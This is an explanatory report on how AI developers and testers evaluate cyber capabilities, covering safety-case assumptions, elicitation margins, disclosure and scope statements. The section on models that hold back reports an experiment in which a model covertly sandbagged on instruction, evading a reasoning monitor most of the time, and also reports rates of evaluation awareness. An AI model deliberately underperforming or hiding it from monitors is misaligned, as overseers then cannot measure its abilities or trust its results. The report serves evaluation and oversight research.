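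The developer then chooses the evaluation settings. In some, a person works with the model through a chat window. In others, the model works alone in a scaffold, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that does more than the chat version. Only then can the developer use the score as evidence, and only if several assumptions hold.

| Step in the argument | What has to be true | How it can fail |
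|---|---|---|
| From cyber risk to known types of attack | Monitoring will catch novel attacks in time | Harm comes too fast, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a product |
| From known attacks to risk models | The list includes the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| From risk models to proxy tasks | The tasks and pass marks predict real usefulness | The developer picks tasks the model does badly, or misses how skills combine |
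| From proxy tasks to evaluation settings | The settings cover how attackers would use the model | The tests omit a more capable set-up |
| From settings to results | Elicitation was good enough and the model did not hold back | Attackers have better data or methods than the testers |

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false but suggest that later versions assign probabilities. If each of the five assumptions had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only 59%. If any of them is false, the model may still be harmless, but the safety case no longer shows that it is.

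The second row depends on the template's weakest assumption, that a model that can't help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That doesn't follow for skilled attackers, who may need help with only one hard step. A developer would therefore need separate risk models for beginners and experts.

The template suggests Cybench as a source of tasks and was written when models did badly on it. Leading models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so this version of the argument fails for them. Goemans and colleagues say that the argument for such models could instead be that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model reliably behaves well even though it could cause harm. OpenAI relied on both arguments for Astra. Claims of inability still matter for weaker models and for thresholds that a strong model has not yet reached.

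### Room for better elicitation

To rule out a capability, a developer has to estimate the best score anyone could get from the model, now or later in its deployment. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, tools and scaffolds on a separate set of practice tasks until further work brings little gain. To account for the most capable attackers, they also recommend fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task. Even fine-tuning may not be enough, because a state could have a private collection of software flaws that makes better training material. They therefore suggest setting the threshold low enough that moderately better elicitation would not make the model dangerous.

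The necessary margin can be large. For example, a hypothetical model scores 30% on a test where 60% would indicate danger. Its score rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and the price of tokens is likely to fall tenfold while the model is in use, so the same budget would buy another 20 points. If a better scaffold would add 15 more, the estimate becomes 65%, so a score of half the threshold is not low enough. This calculation assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate and that the two gains can be added together, and either assumption could be wrong.

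Forecasts of this kind need wide margins because recent ones have been too low. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon overtook AISI's February trend. That trend concerned new models, not better elicitation of an old one, but it shows how quickly expert estimates can become outdated. The margin also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. A company can withdraw a model from its own service and test it again if a better scaffold appears. It can't recall open weights, so the margin for an open model has to cover everything people may learn to do with it.

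Testers can put an upper limit on how much some causes lowered a score. OpenAI does this for refusals in biology by counting every refusal as a correct answer. On one set of 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. Counting refusals and partial refusals as correct raised this to 54, or 90%. The raw score was on the safe side of the 80% threshold, but the adjusted score was not. The same method could work for cyber tests with many refusals, though it doesn't account for correct answers lost to a poor scaffold or a small budget.

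### Models that hold back or recognise a test

A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters much more for ruling a capability out than for showing that it exists, because a model can't fake a working exploit. The possibility of sandbagging therefore doesn't weaken Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could sandbag. They proposed fine-tuning as a check, since training on successful examples should bring out a hidden skill. They noted that this can fail, such as when the examples show a method that doesn't suit the model. A second check is to compare the model's score with the trend in its model family, where a sudden shortfall would be suspicious.

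OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, without being detected. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when it was told to underperform. A second model checked its written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also covers the model's actions, caught only 2.1% on the programming test and almost none on the multiple-choice test.

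OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to reliably catch the model if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag covertly but not that it is inclined to. Still, the result means a developer can't rule out a capability on the grounds that monitors saw no sign of the model holding back.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a related problem. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that it expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the lower of these settings. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere. OpenAI similarly writes that results in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can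 be treated much like results on questions it saw in training, and that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

These figures come from tests of behaviour and don't carry over directly to cyber scores. A CTF is obviously an exercise, and knowing this may make a model try harder, refuse less or give up. In a test built on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, much of Astra's reasoning about the test concerned whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that wrongly decides a task is impossible may stop too soon. Awareness of being tested lowers a score only if the model acts on it, and OpenAI now reports cases where a model does so separately. But it can detect these cases only in written reasoning, and Astra needs to write down less than earlier models. AISI found that without any written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people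 about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Do companies' reports support their claims?

Critics object that companies often publish test results and a conclusion that the model is safe without explaining how one follows from the other. In 2025, OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, partly because they did not succeed often enough at professional-level CTFs. Yet its Deep Research system had solved 70% of these tasks without using the internet, and OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion. The conclusion may have been right, but readers could not tell whether 70% was far below the danger level or just short of it.

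The critics also complain that poor elicitation makes the scores too low to begin with. Meta treated low scores on its own cyber tests as ruling out dangerous capabilities, but others raised one of those scores from 5% to 100% with better elicitation, the same jump as in Barnett and Thiergart's example. The model turned out not to be dangerous, as Meta had concluded, but the low scores did not support that conclusion.

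The companies have a reasonable case on some points. In 2025, Anthropic used a set of CTFs on exploiting flaws in programs to test for minimum skills, arguing that a model without them was unlikely to run an attack alone or be much help to an expert. This is a sound way to rule out a capability, because testers can search more thoroughly for good elicitation methods on simple tasks than on a full attack, but it works only while the model fails the tests. On a separate set of network challenges, which Anthropic called key indicators for catastrophic risk, Claude Opus 4 had already solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones.

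Companies also say that full disclosure would help attackers. OpenAI calls its account of Astra's safeguards a public summary of an internal report, which informed its safety advisers and leadership. For the same reason, and citing an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, it keeps its detailed biological threat scenarios private but shows them to selected outside experts. This is a good reason to withhold an attack scenario or the name of an unpatched product, but a poor one to withhold a pass mark, which would help an attacker little.

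OpenAI's newer biology results partly answer the criticism because they include numerical thresholds. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. On the closest test, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI consulted experts on the thresholds and describes several as difficult to set. But in the same document, OpenAI says its evaluations are a lower bound that better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could exceed, and it doesn't explain why a gap of 0.072 is wide enough to allow for this. The criticism therefore still applies, though the thresholds let readers see where the argument is incomplete.

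### Advice to defenders

The NCSC used a lower bound for a different kind of decision after the Astra models solved Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security, it told British organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to review it. In the same post, Peter Haigh warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation.

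The two statements are consistent because the advice doesn't depend on such proof. An old risk analysis may assume that a complex intrusion requires a skilled team, and a single model doing most of that work in a realistic network is enough to question the assumption. If the models can do more than AISI saw, the case for a review is stronger. But hidden capability could make a decision to release a model wrong.

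Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The twelve successful runs alone would not support this expert judgement, which also draws on knowledge of real networks. An attacker would face obstacles that the test left out, as well as the safeguards and monitoring on public models, which AISI notes in Mathur's report.

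The recommended measures are useful whichever view is right because they also protect against human attackers, so an organisation that takes them loses little if the models prove weaker than feared. They include removing systems from the internet where possible, taking offline any system that nobody can update or monitor, fixing flaws within hours instead of days, and practising how to isolate and restore machines after an attack. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh as saying that only the urgency is new.

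Part of the urgency comes from Haigh's forecast that open models will have abilities like Astra's during 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that open models trail the leading models by four to six months. Safeguards on OpenAI's service would not protect against those models. The date is uncertain because the lag has changed before, and was six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. When AISI reported a narrower gap, it also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Still, an organisation that waits for an open model to pass Zero Energy before reviewing its defences may have no time left to improve them.

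## What should a statement of evaluation scope say?

Most people who act on a cyber score never see the test behind it. For example, the organisations that the NCSC advised to review their defences know only what AISI and journalists published about Zero Energy. A statement of scope is the part of an evaluation report where the tester explains to these readers what they did and how far the result applies. It needs eleven entries, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

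| Field | What to state | Mistake that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The snapshot or checkpoint, its host, and how it differs from the released model | Applying the score to a stronger or weaker version |
| Test dates | The first and last day of the runs | Overlooking a change in the service, or counting a flaw as unknown when it was already public |
| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off | Confusing what the weights can do with what the public can obtain |
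| Scaffold, tools and hints | The software, the internet access and everything the tester told the model | Expecting the same result from an attacker who lacks them |
| Token budget | The cap, what counts towards it, and whether scores were still rising there | Treating a run that was cut short as proof of inability |
| Attempts and scoring | Attempts per task, and what counted as success | Taking the best of many attempts for the usual result |
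| Tasks | How many exist, how many ran and how many have no solution | Reading a share of some tasks as a share of all |
| Untested stages | The parts of an attack that the tester supplied or left out | Crediting the model with a complete attack |
| Known faults | Each fault, and whether it raises or lowers the score | Assuming that every fault hides ability |
| Claim | The broadest sentence that the results support | Leaving readers to write a broader one |
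| Expiry | The events that would make the result out of date | Relying on an old failure |

A tester who reports a token budget should explain how the tokens were counted. At each turn, a model rereads the record of its attempt, and a tester can count those tokens every time or only once. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record. Under a cap of 2.5 million, the model gets about 50 turns if rereading counts and 1,250 if it doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues state that their totals include input, output and reasoning tokens, but not those used by the model that grades the answers. Other testers limit output tokens, turns or hours, so McFadyen and colleagues had to convert these limits before comparing them. They also warn that a success curve can flatten because of a turn limit or a timeout. A tester who reports a plateau should therefore list every limit on the run, not just the token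 limit.

"Safeguards on" can also describe more than one condition. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of attack tasks from one account might trigger this stricter setting without knowing it. The resulting score would be lower than an attacker with a fresh account could get, so the evaluator should state what kind of account the runs used.

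A scope statement should say whether each known fault made the test easier or harder, which matters more than the number of faults. The router fault and the missing protections made Zero Energy easier than its design. Other features of the range have less obvious effects. Help Net Security describes a small network with no cloud services, no real users and none of the neglected old systems that most companies have. Old systems often give an intruder an easy way in, so leaving them out probably made the range harder than many real networks. An attacker could deceive real users, but they could also notice the attack. AISI calls a network without cloud services unusual today, and nobody knows whether their absence raises or lowers the score. Where the effect is unknown, the statement should say "direction unknown" so that readers don't treat the difference as a reason to raise or lower the estimate.

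A completed attack remains evidence about the model version that carried it out, however old the test is, but a failure becomes weaker evidence as soon as someone finds a better way to use the model. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, might do so with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. A change in any of these would make Sol's zero out of date. For instance, if a new scaffold doubled Sol's scores on other tests, the zero would be weak evidence of what Sol can do.

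### Rewriting a claim

Suppose that a developer publishes this sentence about an invented model:

> Model X scores 88% on the benchmark; this is a lower bound.

The benchmark consists of 40 known flaws in web applications. The developer tested a pre-release snapshot with its safeguards off and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It ran 34 of the 40 tasks, and the model solved 30. With a few more invented details, the developer could have written:

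> From 14 to 18 September, we tested a pre-release snapshot of Model X with its cyber safeguards off. It exploited 30 of the benchmark's 40 flaws and failed on 4. We could not run the other 6 because their software would not start, so the result for the full set lies between 75% and 90%. We know of no flaw in the set that is impossible to exploit. For each flaw, the model had one attempt, a description of the flaw, our standard scaffold with a command line, and no internet access. Success meant recovering a hidden string. Each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. Three of the four failed attempts ran out of tokens, and two of the successes came in the second half of the budget, so a larger budget would probably raise the score. Nobody defended the applications, which made success easier. The test did not cover finding flaws or moving through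 a network. The released model has had further refusal training, and we have not tested what its users can obtain. We will repeat the test if we train the model further on code or security, or if anyone reports a higher score.

The new text omits the 88% because that figure describes only the tasks that ran. It also omits the phrase "lower bound", which is unnecessary because the new text specifies what would raise the score and which attackers it applies to. The 30 solved tasks are a lower bound for someone who has this snapshot without safeguards, but not for a customer of the released product.

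The model solved 30 flaws once each, which shows that it can exploit them but not how often. It might solve fewer on a second round. With 30 successes in 34 attempts, the exact 95% interval for the average success rate starts at 72.5%. If the model would always fail the six missing tasks, the lower bound for the full set is about 62%. The 75% is therefore the figure to use for how many of these flaws the model has been shown to exploit, and 62% is the one to use for how reliably it exploits them on one attempt.

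A headline has no room for the full statement, but it can include more than the 88% figure. For example, "Without safeguards, a pre-release version of Model X exploited 30 of 40 known flaws, and 6 of the other 10 never ran" gives the version, the safeguards and the denominator.

A developer who is afraid of claiming too much might instead write:

> We evaluated Model X on selected cybersecurity tasks under specific conditions. The results may understate or overstate the model's abilities and may not predict its real-world performance.

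All of this would still be true if Model X had solved none of the tasks or all of them. A defender can't use this statement to decide whether to worry, or another tester to decide what to repeat. The caveats in the longer statement are useful because each is about a specific factor, and most show whether that factor raises or lowers the score. For example, a reader planning for an attacker with ten times the budget knows to expect more than 30 solved tasks.

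### What two reports on Astra state

Press accounts show that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and the technical report behind it cover nearly all the fields. Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra covers far fewer, but it is a short summary of work done with OpenAI, so Irregular may well have recorded details it did not publish.

| Field | AISI on Zero Energy | Irregular on GPT-6 Astra |
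|---|---|---|
| Version | A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Model name only |
| Test dates | 10 to 13 November for GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Off | Not stated |
| Scaffold, tools and hints | One attack machine, no internet, no login credentials, no guidance beyond the goal | A security goal for each FrontierCyber task; scaffold not stated |
| Token budget | Median use of 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra; a larger budget could help | Not stated |
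| Attempts and scoring | 12 runs for each Astra model, one of them interrupted; success meant recovering an administrator's secret | Verifiable goals; attempts per task not stated |
| Tasks | One range | 86 of 226, 9 of 10 and 20 of 22 solved in the three suites |
| Untested stages | Responding defenders; the intended way in from outside | Escape from the browser's protective barrier |
| Known faults | Router fault, some protections off, old software versions | The same browser barrier, switched off |
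| Claim | The models can take over a simulated, hardened network with no known attack path | Astra could pose "meaningful risk" to real systems, but did not break fully hardened ones |
| Expiry | A corrected range with two starting positions will follow | Not stated |

The entries on internet access and the next version of the range come from Mathur, who quotes AISI on both. Some of AISI's entries could be more complete. For instance, the token entry gives the median number used per run but not the maximum allowed, which a reader needs to judge Sol's failures.

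Irregular's main result is hard to interpret because the report doesn't say how many attempts Astra had at each task. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber tasks, or 38%. If it had one attempt at each, 38% is its single-attempt success rate. If it had four, and one success counted as solving the task, that rate could be as low as 11%, assuming the tasks were equally difficult. For its two other suites, Irregular gives both the average success rate and the number of tasks that Astra solved at least once. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34 tasks, is more reliable, since it holds as long as both models had the same number of attempts and the same budget. That seems likely, though the report doesn't confirm it.

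Stating the main conditions takes little space. For The Last Ones, AISI put most of them in a chart caption: the average number of steps completed over ten runs, a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and a label on any line that shows only a model's best attempt.

The captions to AISI's CTF charts give the token limits, which readers need to compare results across difficulty levels. AISI allowed models up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the easier two of four levels and up to 50 million on the harder two. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, with a token limit twenty times the one for the easier tasks. A reader who compared the charts without knowing this would underestimate how much harder the expert tasks are. The captions also show that older models had ten runs on the easier tasks and newer ones had five, which makes the newer models' averages less precise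 but doesn't bias them.

A statement of scope also needs a history of corrections. OpenAI corrected the HealthBench results in its Astra system card 19 days after publishing the card, and anyone who had copied the old figures needed to know that they had changed. A tester who finds a fault after publication should add it to the list with a date and leave the original number visible beside the corrected one.

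### Where the recommendations differ

Several groups have recommended what evaluators should report, each focusing on a different part of the problem. McFadyen and colleagues ask for scores at many budgets and a full account of the protocol. Abraham and Bucknall want to know which model the tester used. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, asks who could do harm with the model. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes how to make a test valid inside a company. A tester could follow most of this advice at once, but some of the recommendations conflict.

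The first conflict is over which version to test. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists comparing models at similar stages of development as a good industry practice. A company that follows this advice compares one unfinished model with another. Abraham and Bucknall count an evaluation as tied to a model only if the evaluator names a fixed identifier that customers can call. They consider the link between a score and a product complete only if the document names the exact version, outsiders can still use that version, and the method is detailed enough for them to repeat the evaluation. A score from an internal checkpoint normally fails the second condition, however good the test was. The sensible course is to use early checkpoints to track progress and repeat at least a few tasks on the released snapshot.

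The industry report also lets developers begin with a subset of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come close to a level of concern. This saves money but makes some dangerous models easier to miss. Suppose a model can solve 16 of 40 tasks, and the developer runs ten at random and stops if the model solves two or fewer. About 13% of the time, the developer would stop there and publish a score of 20% or less instead of 40%. Developers can still use this method if they state the size of the subset, how they chose the tasks and what result would have led them to run the others.

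Component changes are a better basis for an expiry condition than "material" changes in performance, because a provider always knows when it has replaced a component. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno recommends that government agencies require a new assessment after "material changes in model performance". Abraham and Bucknall object that existing rules often depend on words like "material" without defining them. Their own proposal also covers changes to components, such as a new classifier.

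CSIS wants a claim to contain more than the others do. Musheno argues that a capability is dangerous only if it removes an obstacle for a particular attacker, so evaluators should name the attacker, the resources the attacker already has, the obstacle the model removes, and the work people still have to do. None of the cyber tests in which a model works alone provides all of this. AISI's claim about Zero Energy, for instance, names a network but no attacker. Leaving out the attacker seems acceptable in a test report, because the same result may matter to a criminal group and a state for different reasons. But a developer who uses the report to justify a release has to name the attacker, because the decision depends on who the attacker is.

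For sets of questions, a written statement may not be enough at all. Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers publish a reference version of the scoring software that others can run. They list nine settings that a tester has to fix:

- the prompt template and the chat format
- how the model chooses its words, the maximum length of an answer and the signals that end it
- how the software extracts an answer, what it accepts as correct and which questions it counts
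- how it combines the results

Few readers would work through such a list in prose, and a small error in one setting can ruin a score, as it did for GPT-5.4 on SecEval. Code specifies all nine settings. The rest of the statement is still needed because code doesn't show whether the tested version is the one on sale or which parts of an attack the questions leave out.

### "Lower bound" as an excuse

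One objection to the phrase "lower bound" is that no result could prove it wrong. Whether a model solves 10% of the tasks or all of them, the tester can say that its real ability is higher, as AISI did after the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. A developer can also use the phrase to protect itself if the model later proves dangerous, by pointing out that it had called the score a minimum.

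The objection that a lower-bound claim can't be refuted is half right. Another tester can check the claim that "the model can do at least this" by repeating the runs with the same snapshot and protocol. If the model then succeeds far less often, the stated lower bound was too high. But no failed search for a better protocol can refute the claim that "the model can probably do more", because there is always another prompt to try.

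A statement that a model may be more capable than its score shows can be tested if it names a cause. For example, Seah and colleagues doubled the token budget for Model E, an open model in the NAAIMES exercise with a low Cybench score, and this had little effect. The score is still a lower bound on Model E's ability, but a report can no longer cite the token budget as a reason to think that ability is much higher.

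Where a tester has measured the effect, the statement should include its size. For example, Lee and Brumley's reminders let GPT-5.5 gain limited control on 9 more ExploitBench flaws, so a report on the plain scaffold could state that that scaffold missed at least 9. For token budgets, the tester can roughly estimate the size from the slope at the cap and use it to make a prediction. In the Model X example, the model solved two of the 34 tasks in the last doubling of the budget, so the developer could predict that the next doubling will add one or two more. A rerun with 5 million tokens would test this prediction.

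AISI names reasons its results may understate the Astra models' abilities, such as the scaffold and the budget, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. A perfect score can't rise, so the estimate can't be in percentage points. AISI could predict how much faster GPT-6.2 Astra would finish with a better scaffold, or whether it would still succeed once the router is fixed. Sol, which scored zero, could be tested more simply. If it failed again with twice the time and computing power, AISI would have less reason to blame those limits for its score.

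When the tester has neither a measurement nor a likely cause, the accurate wording is "we did not look for a better protocol". "Lower bound" seems to claim more, because it can suggest that the model is more capable than its score shows.

A developer that expects a model to have hidden ability has to compare its danger threshold with the highest score it thinks the model could reach. If it bases its decision on the measured score and merely notes that the score is a lower bound, it leaves the public with the risk that the model is more capable than the score shows.

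### What testers can keep secret

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything, since published tasks can end up in training data and descriptions of unfixed flaws can help attackers. Irregular withholds the technical details of what Astra found because some of the flaws may still exist in software people use. CSIS recommends disclosing enough about methods and limits for an audit, but no instructions that would enable misuse. Evaluators can usually replace the sensitive detail with something that still lets readers check the claim.

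| What the tester withholds | What the tester can publish instead |
|---|---|
| The tasks | Their number, type and difficulty, and a few retired examples |
| The name of a product with an unrepaired flaw | The kind of product, which protections were on, and when the name will follow |
| A working attack | What it achieved, and confirmation from the product's maker |
| The code of a strong scaffold | Its tools, and how much it adds to the score of a public scaffold |

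The scaffold is the hardest part to disclose. The score depends on it, but an attacker could directly use a scaffold that a tester has spent months improving. Reporting the gain over a public scaffold is a fair compromise. Other testers can reproduce the public scaffold's score and see how much of the final result they have to take on trust.

A tester can also prove later that it removed no tasks from a secret list. Before the first run, the tester publishes a hash of the list, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. After retiring the tasks, the tester publishes the list, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. The list should include some random text so that outsiders can't confirm a guess about its contents by hashing the guess. The hash doesn't show that the tester scored the runs correctly, so an auditor has to check the scoring against the records.

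The remaining fields give an attacker almost nothing. Knowing that a tester switched safeguards off, allowed four attempts or failed to run six tasks doesn't help anyone break into a network. The cost of a successful run is a little more useful, because criminals can learn from it that an attack may be cheap. But defenders need the same figure to judge how many attackers could afford one, and AISI published it. A tester who leaves out the version, the safeguards, the budget, the number of attempts or the number of tasks makes the claim impossible to check without making anyone safer.

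Even with a complete statement of scope, an outsider who repeats a test on a released model risks losing access if the provider's terms of service forbid benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest, so that a provider couldn't use its terms to stop researchers from checking its scores.
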